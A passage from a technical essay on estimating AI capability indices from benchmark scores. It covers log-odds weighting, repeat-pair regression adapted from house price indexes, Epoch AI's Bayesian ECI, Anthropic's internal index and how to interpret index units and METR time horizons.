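| Score | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in log-odds | Weight relative to a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Scores near the ceiling are the least precise in log-odds, although they look the most precise in percentage points. Pairs that end near the ceiling or start near zero therefore lose weight automatically, so this stage needs no separate rule for retiring a saturated benchmark. The formula is rough at 99%, where the model has missed only two questions.

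This formula should use the score fitted in the first stage, not the observed score. Otherwise a model that scores 97% through good luck gets less weight than one that scores 93% through bad luck, and the index comes out slightly too low. Weighting houses by how fast their prices rose causes the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent, but they often aren't, because testers may run each question several times or write several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat related answers as a group. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by nine, so 900 answers may give only as much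 information as 100 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true variances about three to six times the reported ones.

An error in the opposite direction is to add the sampling variances of the two scores in a repeat pair as if they were independent, which overstates the noise in their difference. Both scores come from the same questions, and a question that is easy for one model is usually easy for the next, so some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels. Suppose a 198-question benchmark goes from 50% to 80%, and the second model correctly answers 90% of the questions that the first one got right. Adding the two sampling variances gives 0.052, but the variance of the difference is only 0.039. Calculating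 the variance of the difference requires the results for each question, and many scores are published without them.

### How much of the error is sampling noise?

Sampling noise probably accounts for rather little of the scatter in benchmark scores. In Zhu's capability model, scores scatter around their fitted log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.449, a variance of 0.20. The sampling variance of a 50% score on 198 questions is 0.02 on the same scale. The remaining scatter includes drift, differences between harnesses, models that are unusually good at one kind of task, and errors in the capability model itself.

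This greatly reduces the advantage of a large test. Based on sampling noise alone, a 50% score on 3,000 questions should get 75 times the weight of a 50% score on 40 questions. If both have a further variance of 0.20, the ratio falls to 1.5. An index weighted by number of questions would give far too much weight to a few huge benchmarks.

Zhu's figure doesn't show how much of the extra variance builds up over time and how much is new with each score. A peculiar harness affects a pair whether its scores are two months or two years apart. It therefore makes sense to allow for a third kind of error, with a variance of κ² per score:

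variance of a benchmark pair = v₁ + v₂ + 2κ² + gap × τ²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the sampling variances of the two scores, and τ² is the variance of benchmark-specific drift per period. In the second stage, the analyst subtracts v₁ + v₂ from each squared residual and regresses the remainder on the time gap. The constant estimates 2κ² and the slope estimates τ².

### The three-benchmark example, reweighted

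Benchmark A rose by 1.2528 in log-odds from period 0 to period 1, B rose by 1.7346 from period 1 to period 2, and C rose by 3.5835 from period 0 to period 2. Suppose each score has a total noise variance of 0.02 and drift adds 0.06 per period.

| Pair | Noise | Drift | Total variance | Weight relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 0.02 | 1 × 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B | 2 × 0.02 | 1 × 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |
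| C | 2 × 0.02 | 2 × 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.625 |

Weighted least squares picks the I₁ and I₂ that minimise

(I₁ − 1.2528)² / 0.10 + (I₂ − I₁ − 1.7346)² / 0.10 + (I₂ − 3.5835)² / 0.16

The unweighted regression split the disagreement between C and the other two, 0.5961, into three equal parts. The weighted regression splits it in proportion to the variances, so A and B each absorb 0.10/0.36 of it and C absorbs 0.16/0.36:

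I₁ = 1.2528 + 0.1656 = 1.42

I₂ = 3.5835 − 0.2649 = 3.32

Weighting changes the index from 0, 1.45, 3.38 to 0, 1.42, 3.32. No other split between noise and drift would have moved it much further. If all the variance came from noise, the three pairs would have equal variances and the index would be the same as the unweighted one. If it all came from drift, C would have twice the variance of A and the index would be 0, 1.40, 3.29.

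The standard errors depend on the variances much more than the index values do. With these figures, the standard error of I₂ is 0.30. Leaving out drift and keeping only the noise would raise I₂ by just 0.06 but lower its standard error to 0.16. At least in an index like this one, the main reason to estimate the variances carefully is to get accurate error bars.

All six scores in the example have the same noise. If each benchmark had 198 questions, the sampling formula would give pair variances of 0.105, 0.120 and 0.208, and an index of 0, 1.40 and 3.30. C would lose a little more weight because it started at 10%, where log-odds are noisy.

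### Too few pairs to estimate the variances

The example takes its variances as given, and they could not have been estimated from its three pairs. After the unweighted regression, each pair's squared residual is 0.04. A second-stage regression of these values on the time gap would therefore have a slope of zero, which would imply that there is no drift.

The residuals are also far too small for variances of 0.10 and 0.16, because two index values fitted to three pairs can follow much of the noise. In general, fitting k index values to N pairs with equal variances gives an average squared residual of about (N − k)/N of the true variance. With 60 pairs and 20 quarterly values, this estimate is a third too low. Restricted maximum likelihood, a standard way of estimating variances, corrects for this.

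Even a large dataset leaves the drift variance uncertain. With 8,945 pairs, Case and Shiller's slope for Atlanta had a standard error of 0.00027, more than a third of the slope. With 100 similar pairs, the standard error would be about 0.0026, over three times the slope. Drift may be easier to detect in benchmarks than in house prices, but a capability index with 100 pairs would probably still estimate it poorly.

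The estimates can be negative. Nagaraja and colleagues could not compute one version of the Case–Shiller index for Kansas City because some of the fitted weights were negative. *OFHEO House Price Indexes* (Calhoun, 1996) explains that the American housing regulator of the time avoided this by dropping the constant. The regulator assumed that whatever was unusual about a house's price was the same at every sale and therefore cancelled within a pair.

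For benchmarks, the variance formula should include a constant term because sampling noise doesn't cancel completely between two scores. Without that term, the variance shrinks to almost nothing as the time gap does, so two scores a week apart would get enormous weight. The formula should therefore keep the sampling variances as a floor, and neither κ² nor τ² should be allowed to fall below zero.

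Estimating a separate variance for each benchmark makes the problem worse. Zhu tried this in the capability model, and it failed on benchmarks with few scores (the smallest had five). The model could fit such a benchmark almost perfectly, so its estimated variance approached zero and its weight grew without limit. Zhu therefore estimated one variance for all 64 benchmarks.

A compromise between one shared variance and 64 separate ones is to start from a prior value and adjust it using the data. Suppose earlier work suggests a drift variance of 0.06, and the analyst gives it the same weight as 20 pairs. If ten new pairs give an estimate of −0.03, the combined value is (20 × 0.06 − 10 × 0.03)/30 = 0.03. The weight of 20 pairs is a judgement, so the analyst should publish the index under several weights.

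### When variance does not grow in a straight line

Under the random walk, error variance grows in proportion to the time gap. The variance would grow faster if each benchmark kept deviating from the index in the same direction, which is likely when some benchmarks respond more steeply than others to the same progress. For example, a benchmark that gains 0.45 more than the index in each of two periods is 0.90 ahead after the second, so doubling the time gap quadruples its squared error.

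Variance would grow more slowly if deviations faded. This could happen if one developer got ahead on a skill, its rivals noticed, and scores on the other benchmarks had caught up a year later.

Calhoun's version of the housing method allows for both by adding a term in the squared gap:

variance = A × gap + B × gap²

The curve bends upwards if B is positive and downwards if B is negative. If B is negative, the fitted variance eventually falls and can drop below zero, so the formula is unsafe for gaps longer than those in the data. The curve isn't clearly better for houses either. Nagaraja and colleagues plotted the residual variance against the gap for Orlando and Philadelphia, and found that the straight line with a constant fitted better than the curve.

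A simple check is to group pairs by time gap and average the squared residuals in each group, as Dreiman and Pennington-Cross did to confirm their formula. Few benchmarks stay useful for years, so the groups with long gaps will contain few pairs, mostly from those benchmarks.

Some pairs will be outliers under any weighting formula. S&P Dow Jones Indices reduces the weight of sale pairs with extreme price changes in either direction, which affects 10% to 15% of pairs in large metropolitan areas. It also discards any pair less than six months apart. Neither rule carries over easily to AI, where scores on a new benchmark can jump within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. A rule that discounts or discards sudden large gains would suppress the evidence that progress had sped up. It is better to check why a pair is extreme before reducing its weight.

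### Errors that pairs share

So far we have assumed that each pair's error is independent of the others. This assumption fails when a benchmark has three or more scores, because consecutive changes share a middle score, and the noise in that score gives their errors a covariance of −σ_N².

Case and Shiller's model leaves out that covariance, which gives it what Nagaraja and colleagues (2010) call a "curious feature", in that learning about a middle sale seems to increase the variance of the total price change. The feature disappears once the covariance is included. With the variances of the worked example, a benchmark with scores in periods 0, 1 and 2 has two pairs with a variance of 0.10 each. The sum of the two changes has a variance of 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.16, the same as C has for that span.

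Generalised least squares corrects this by using a full covariance matrix, which holds each pair's variance and its covariance with every other pair. With the correct covariances, regressing changes gives the same index as regressing scores with an effect for each benchmark.

Errors shared by different benchmarks do more damage. A single new model often sets records on many tests at once. If it is better at everything, that is progress and belongs in the index, but its developer may also have run all the tests with an unusually generous setup. Suppose this adds 0.1 to the log-odds of both A and B in period 1. A's change is then 0.1 too large and B's is 0.1 too small. The direct estimate for period 1 (from A) and the indirect one (C minus B) are both 0.1 too high, so they agree as well as before. The index is wrong by the full 0.1, and the error does not appear in the residuals.

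Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much if their errors are correlated. Suppose twenty benchmarks each provide one pair of measurements covering the same two dates, and the change in each pair has an error variance of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average change is 0.07. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.3, the standard error is 0.18, about the same as with three independent benchmarks.

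A full covariance matrix can represent shared errors, but the analyst has to decide where they are likely. The obvious places to expect them are between scores for the same model that come from the same tester or measure the same skill. Scores from independent testers give the best evidence of how large these errors are.

### Standard errors for the index

The standard error of a change in the index also depends on the covariance between the index values. In the worked example, I₁ has a standard error of 0.27 and I₂ has one of 0.30. The change from period 1 to period 2 has a standard error of 0.27, because both values depend on the same pairs and their errors partly cancel. Treating the values as independent would give 0.40. In Zhu's price index, ignoring this covariance made the standard errors of monthly changes 7.6 times too large at the median.

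An analyst who doubts the variance formula can use a clustered bootstrap. The analyst draws benchmarks at random with replacement, keeping all of a benchmark's pairs together, recomputes the index, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the standard errors without assuming that drift is a random walk. Resampling benchmarks does not account for model-specific errors that affect many benchmarks, so the analyst has to resample models or developers too.

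Some resamples leave periods unconnected, so no index can be computed. With A, B and C, this happens whenever the same benchmark is drawn three times, which is one resample in nine. Zhu, who resampled price listings, had to drop 2.2% of the draws for one comparison, and warns that the intervals from the remaining draws are slightly too narrow because the dropped draws had the least data. A capability index could lose more than a third of its resamples if a single benchmark links the older models to the newer ones, because with twenty benchmarks, any particular one is missing from 36% of resamples.

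## Estimating model capability and benchmark difficulty together

A joint model uses every score in the table to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time. Unlike repeat-sales regression, it lets benchmarks respond differently to capability and does not rely on record scores. Ho and colleagues built such a model, and Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

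### Capability, difficulty and slope

The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ undoes the log-odds conversion, so the formula can also be written as

log-odds of the score = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability a model needs to score 50%. The slope α_b is the gain in log-odds from one extra unit of capability. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how much the tasks on a benchmark differ in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so scores rise quickly over a narrow range of capability, whereas they rise slowly if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

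A model with a single capability value can score very differently on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an ECI of 142.0, and it scored 78% on a mock AIME mathematics contest but 19% on FrontierMath. The formula can fit both scores with a higher difficulty value for FrontierMath.

The formula does not include dates, developers or training compute, so any rise in estimated capabilities over time comes from the scores.

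### How the joint model extends the repeat regression

Suppose every slope is 1, and replace the capability of each model with a single value I_t for the frontier in period t. The formula becomes

log-odds of the best score on b in period t = I_t − D_b

This is the earlier regression with benchmark and period effects.

In the earlier three-benchmark example, benchmark C rose by 3.58 in log-odds, while A and B together rose by 2.99. A free slope can remove this disagreement, because if C has a slope of 1.2 and the others have slopes of 1, all three benchmarks fit an index of 0, 1.25, 2.99.

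That perfect fit is not evidence that C is steeper. A benchmark has two parameters, so its curve can exactly fit the scores of any two models with different capabilities. For example, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath. Together with GPT-5 mini's 19%, this implies a slope of 0.31 and a difficulty of about 147, but the curve would pass through both points even if one of the scores were a fluke. Unless a prior restricts the slopes, a benchmark needs at least three scores to help compare models, and a model needs at least two to help compare benchmarks. The joint model therefore needs many ordinary scores as well as record-setting ones.

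### Why equal slopes mislead

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. (The ARC-AGI in this comparison is an older test than ARC-AGI-3.)

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
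| Gain in log-odds from ten ECI points | 0.8 | 2.1 |

In a regression that gives both benchmarks the same slope, a ten-point improvement on ARC-AGI would count as 2.6 times more progress than one on WeirdML.

A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174, a record. At that level, the formula predicts scores of 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML. Another ten ECI points would add only 0.2 percentage points on ARC-AGI but about five on WeirdML.

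### Fitting the Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues took their 1,324 scores from Epoch AI's collection. Epoch AI had run five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup. Scores for the other benchmarks came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same harness for every model. Where a model had scores under several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which slightly favours models that people tested under more settings.

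They also left out systems built for one benchmark, such as the many specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified. These systems rarely take other tests, so they do little to link benchmarks, and their scores could make the underlying model look better than it is. Including only models with scores on at least four benchmarks has a similar purpose. When they varied this threshold, most capability estimates stayed about the same, but lower thresholds produced more outliers.

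The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise

sum of (observed score − predicted score)² + penalty

The penalty is standard L2 regularisation, which grows with the squares of the parameters. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every test it took would have an infinite estimated capability. The search starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and takes a few seconds.

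The fit squares errors in percentage points rather than log-odds, which greatly affects how much weight each score gets. The same small gain in capability moves a score of 95% only about a fifth as far as a score of 50%. Least squares squares that factor, so the 95% score has only about 4% as much influence on the model's estimated capability as the 50% score.

### Two things the scores cannot determine

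Fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at zero settles the zero point of the scale, but the unit is just as arbitrary. Doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged:

2α_b × (C_m/2 − D_b/2) = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

Any other factor works too, including −1, which would turn the scale upside down and put the weakest model at the top.

Ho and colleagues therefore also set WinoGrande's slope to 1, which fixes the scale's unit and direction. GPT-4 then scores 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65. Their results changed little when they used a different benchmark to fix the scale.

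The model has 179 capability parameters, 38 difficulty parameters and 38 slope parameters. Two are fixed using WinoGrande, which leaves 253 free, or one for every 5.2 scores.

### How well the formula fits

For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² is 0.71, meaning that the model explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores within each benchmark. For those with more than 40 scores, the average is 0.81. The R² for all benchmarks pooled together is 0.86, but this is an easier test because much of the pooled variation comes from differences in benchmark difficulty, which the model has a parameter for.

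The mean squared error is 0.0098, so predictions typically miss by about ten percentage points. A miss of that size on one benchmark is weak evidence about a model, which is one reason to require several scores per model.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it did about as well in cross-validation. The two curves agree closely in the middle and differ near the ends, where scores are least informative about capability.

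### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their statistical model somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few AI systems do well on a new benchmark, so nearly all its scores lie on the flat bottom of the sigmoid, and the statistical model has to extrapolate to estimate the capability needed to score 50%.

An invented example shows how fragile the estimate of a benchmark's difficulty can be. Two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.6 score 1% and 2% on a new test. The curve through these points has a slope of 1.17 and a difficulty of 5.9. If the better model had scored 3% instead, the slope would be 1.87 and the difficulty 4.5. That change of one percentage point moves the estimated difficulty by more than the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

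When models have almost no successes on a benchmark, their scores give little more than a rough lower bound on its difficulty. The difficulty estimate stabilizes once some models score in the middle of the range.

### From least squares to a Bayesian index

Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one in 2026, probably in the second half of the year. The statistician Alexander Barry announced in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that he would start managing the index on 25 May, and later wrote Epoch AI's explanation of the new method. Tim H (2026) treated the change as recent in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, dated 17 November.

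Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the Bayesian approach gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. It keeps the earlier sigmoid formula but changes the noise model, the priors and the error bars.

| | Ho and colleagues | ECI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | At least four scores | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |
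| Noise | Same for every score | Separate level for each benchmark, smaller near 0% and 100% |
| Limits on the parameters | Penalty on their squares | Prior distributions |
| Fixed points of the scale | WinoGrande at difficulty 0, slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 |
| Error bars | Change in a capability that raises the loss by 5% | 90% credible interval |

The rule about four informative scores only determines which models are included. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0% and 100%. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index excludes leaderboards that rate models with Elo scores, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

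### Noise in the new version

Epoch AI now assumes that observed scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation is

2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, which equals the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. With a σ_b of 0.1, the standard deviation is ten percentage points at 50%, six at 90% and two at 99%. Sampling noise has the same shape. In fact, a σ_b of 0.1 gives exactly the noise of a test with 25 independent questions.

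Most benchmarks have far more than 25 questions, so σ_b mainly reflects differences between harnesses and models' particular strengths. Epoch AI also centres its prior on 0.1. That value agrees well with the ten-point error in Ho and colleagues' fit and with the scatter in Zhu's model, which is about 11 points for a score of 50%.

Under this distribution, scores near 0% or 100% get more weight than they did under least squares. With a σ_b of 0.1, a score of 95% carries about 27% as much information about capability as a score of 50%, compared with 4% under least squares. The extra weight is sensible if the noise shrinks near the ceiling, but it has an awkward side effect.

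Epoch AI still has to move scores of 0 and 1 slightly inward, to 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H found that the choice of these limits affects the results. This happens because, in a beta likelihood, a score's effect on the model's estimated capability depends on the score's log-odds. A perfect score has log-odds of 6.9 if it is moved to 0.999, but 9.2 if it is moved to 0.9999.

Suppose a model's other results predict 95% on some benchmark and it scores 100%. With a σ_b of 0.1, changing the limit from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases that score's upward pull on the estimated capability by 66%. Under least squares, the same change increases the pull by less than 2%, because it moves the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Modelling the number of correct answers would avoid the arbitrary limit, because such a model allows perfect scores, but it requires knowing how many questions each test had.

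### Priors

A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution for each parameter, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. For capabilities and difficulties, Epoch AI uses flat priors from −50 to 50 on a raw scale, where most slopes are around 1. Unlike the old penalty, which acted like a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the flat priors don't pull extreme estimates towards the middle. This matters most for the strongest models, because their capability estimates are extreme.

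Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors. Each benchmark gets its own slope, but the model also estimates from the data how much slopes usually vary. The slope estimate for a benchmark with forty scores depends largely on those scores, while the estimate for one with four depends more on the other benchmarks. This is a more formal version of the compromise between one shared variance and 64 separate ones, and it makes the kind of failure Zhu met on benchmarks with few scores much less likely.

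The starting assumption is that about two thirds of slopes lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical slope. ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times WeirdML's, a fairly ordinary difference under that assumption.

On the raw scale, the difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must multiply to one. These two constraints fix the scale's zero point and unit, as WinoGrande did for Ho and colleagues, but without depending on any one benchmark. Slopes must also be positive, so higher values on the scale always mean greater capability.

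### What the 90% intervals mean

The fitting software draws thousands of sets of values for all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to how plausible it is given the scores and the priors. A model's ECI is its average capability across these draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Capabilities, difficulties and slopes are so strongly correlated that a standard setup needs about 12,000 draws in each of its four chains (independent runs of the sampler). Epoch AI therefore starts with a short pilot run to estimate the correlations, after which about 1,000 draws per chain give the same results in less time.

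In Epoch AI's published figures, o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6 with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0, which extends further below the estimate than above it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) and o3 at 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The last two intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether one model is better, because an error in the estimated difficulty of a test both models took moves both capability estimates in the same direction. With the Bayesian version, an analyst can count the draws in which o3 is ahead, so that these shared errors cancel.

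Each draw is also rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two models have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The other models' intervals therefore include the uncertainty about the two anchors, which grows with distance from them.

For a model at 140, halfway between the anchors, the error in its ECI is its own raw error minus half of each anchor's. For a model at 170, the error is its own raw error plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet's minus twice GPT-5's. If all three raw errors were independent with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would be 1.2 points for the model at 140 and 2.4 for the model at 170. Because the anchors' errors affect every model's score, two new models can both have wide intervals even when the data show clearly which is better.

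### Whole benchmarks or single questions?

Item response theory (IRT), the branch of educational testing this formula comes from, usually gives each question its own difficulty and slope, and uses data on whether each person got each question right. Ho and colleagues instead use each model's average score on a benchmark, so the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU become a single number for each model. They chose averages because they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks, and nothing more detailed is published for many benchmarks.

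This choice makes the index depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count as two benchmarks, which gives the same questions about twice the weight.

Giving each benchmark its own noise level, as Epoch AI now does, leaves this problem unsolved. Suppose a 198-question test has a noise level of ten percentage points. At a score of 50%, only an eighth of the noise variance comes from the sample of questions, and the rest comes from things like the harness and the AI system's particular strengths. Each half of the test would therefore be only slightly noisier than the whole. The statistical model would treat the two halves' errors as independent even though they mostly coincide, so the split would still raise the test's weight by a factor of about 1.8.

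Average scores can also fail to follow a sigmoid. If half the questions on a benchmark have a difficulty of 130 and the other half 160, all with a slope of 0.3, a model with a capability of 140 scores 48% and one with a capability of 150 scores 52%. The curve is almost flat in the middle, where a sigmoid is steepest, so a joint model fitted only to the averages would misjudge progress in that range. The two groups of questions would be obvious in question-level data.

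*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on statistical models for evaluations. The guidance separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It highlights generalised linear mixed models, which can treat the questions as a sample from that population. A capability index is closer to the second kind of accuracy, since it is meant to measure more than skill at a particular set of questions. Ho and colleagues would also like to move to question-level data, but doing so now would mean giving up many benchmarks.

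### How sparse overlap widens the intervals

The joint model estimates the relative difficulty of two benchmarks from AI models tested on both, or from longer chains of shared models and benchmarks. In repeat-sales regression, a single chain of pairs is enough to put two periods on one scale. When the joint model estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, whether a single chain is enough depends on which models and benchmarks form it.

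If an old and a new group of models were tested on different sets of benchmarks, testing models from both groups on one common benchmark puts everything on the same scale through that benchmark's difficulty and slope. If the only link is one model tested on both sets, it fixes the scale's origin but not its unit. The distances of the new models and benchmarks from that model could all be doubled, and the new benchmarks' slopes halved, without changing any predicted score. Linking the groups through shared models therefore requires at least two that differ in capability.

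Even two shared models may not be enough when scores are noisy. Suppose the two models are truly five points apart, and each group's benchmarks measure each model with a standard error of three points. Each group then measures the gap with a standard error of 4.2 points, so the relative size of the two groups' units is almost unknown. A Bayesian fit will still produce estimates for both groups, because its prior assumes that the new benchmarks have slopes broadly similar to the old ones. The resulting intervals should be wide, but they are reliable only if that assumption holds.

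Ho and colleagues start their main analysis with models from 2023 because they had only a handful of models from the previous four years, with about 100 scores between them. When they included these earlier models, they estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but they warn that the estimates for the earliest models are especially unreliable.

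### Anthropic's internal index

In April 2026, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code to track its own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls this version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fits all the scores in one statistical model so that public and internal benchmarks share a difficulty scale. A model tested at several levels of reasoning effort counts as several models, and Anthropic plots the highest value in the trend.

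Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public data to the private data, so Anthropic warns that AECI values are not comparable with public ECI values. The many private benchmarks can help measure the distances between Claude models if enough Claude models have scores on them. They help much less in placing Claude models relative to other companies' models, because that depends on the few models and benchmarks that connect the two datasets.

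Even with hundreds of benchmarks, the estimate for the newest model can be imprecise. Most of the benchmarks were easier than Claude Mythos Preview's level, so its AECI had larger error bars. Anthropic is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. It kept the set it already tracked internally and acknowledges that this is itself a selection. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's figures without its private scores.

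Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. This shows how much the index depends on particular benchmarks, but it probably understates the total uncertainty, because any two subsets share most of their benchmarks and so give similar results. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, the spread across such subsets is half the true standard error. If the same holds roughly for the AECI, the error bars should be about twice as wide.

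## What the units of a capability index mean

Epoch AI sets the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on its index at 20 points by convention. An arbitrary unit is not a problem if it stays the same size along the whole scale. Degrees Celsius are also arbitrary, but heating water from 10 to 20 degrees takes about as much energy as heating it from 60 to 70.

An interval scale has steps that are all the same size. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. Most statements about the pace of AI progress need an interval scale.

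### One trend, three shapes

Suppose four models come out a year apart, with index values of 140, 150, 160 and 170. For each model, the table shows the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time, assuming this length doubles every five index points. It also shows the score that Epoch AI's formula predicts for the model on ARC-AGI.

| Year | Index | Task length | Predicted ARC-AGI score |
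|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 0.5 hours | 25% |
| 2 | 150 | 2 hours | 72% |
| 3 | 160 | 8 hours | 96% |
| 4 | 170 | 32 hours | 99% |

The index rises by ten points every year. Task length rises by 1.5, 6 and then 24 hours, which looks like rapid acceleration, while the ARC-AGI score rises by 47, 24 and then 3 points, which looks like a slowdown. The models are in the same order in all three columns, so evidence about the order can't show whether progress is steady, accelerating or slowing.

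Some claims stay true under any change of scale that preserves order. If one company matches a rival's model nine months later, the lag is nine months on every such scale. If one company takes six months to get from 140 to 150 and another takes twelve, the first was twice as fast over that range, whatever the units. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight trend into a curve, but it can't introduce an abrupt change in slope.

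Comparing the speed of growth in a low range of the index with the speed in a high range requires each point to represent the same amount of capability. For example, METR found that Anthropic's internal index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The later models score higher, so if a point in their range represented about half as much capability as a point lower down, capability growth would not have sped up.

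### The case against a natural y-axis

Some critics argue that capability has no natural y-axis, so there is no answer to whether equal steps on an index represent equal steps in capability. An index involves two conversions, first from benchmark scores to an estimated number, and then from that number to whatever people mean by capability. These conversions preserve the order of systems if both are always increasing, but they preserve the spacing between systems only if both are linear, and nobody has shown that either is.

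The sigmoid determines the spacing in the first conversion. In log-odds, going from 70% to 90% on a benchmark counts as 1.6 times as much progress as going from 50% to 70%. The two steps are equal under the straight-line alternative that Ho and colleagues tried, which predicted scores about as well. Overlapping benchmarks make the choice of curve matter less, because a model near the top of one test may be in the middle of a harder one. But the joint model still assumes that benchmark curves differ only in position and steepness.

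That assumption matters because people design new tests to separate the current models, so tests may get steeper as capability grows. The joint model can be used to distinguish steeper tests from faster progress, but this depends on the overlap between old and new tests and on the assumed curve.

The second conversion is harder to defend. Typing speed has a scale with a true zero and may well correlate with skill at office work, but someone who types twice as fast isn't twice as good at the job. The odds of answering mathematics questions correctly could likewise correlate with mathematical ability without being proportional to it.

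### Equal steps in log-odds

Within the model, a given gap in ECI points can be read as a fixed multiple of a model's odds of success on a particular benchmark. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, wherever they fall on the scale. If all benchmarks had the same slope, the factor would also be the same on every benchmark, much as a given gap in Elo ratings implies the same odds between any two chess players.

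Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also says that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI units. The formula supports the claim about odds, but how impressive a jump is remains a matter of judgement.

Even the claim about odds is an assumption, and it may not hold on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI published individual scores alongside an early version of the index, including many on a mock AIME mathematics contest, one of the benchmarks the index uses. The nine models within one point of 130 average 13% on it, and the twelve within one point of 140 average 69% (counting different effort settings as different models). GPT-5, at about 150, averages 89% over two settings. The log-odds therefore rise by 2.7 over the first ten points but by only 1.3, about half as much, over the next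 ten. With a single model at the top, this could be a quirk of GPT-5 or of the test's hardest questions.

### Human working time as a unit

The other reply is to tie the index to something outside it. The usual choice is METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate:

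P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The formula is the same as the joint model's, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty, but difficulty now comes mostly from timing people on the tasks rather than from the AI systems' scores.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

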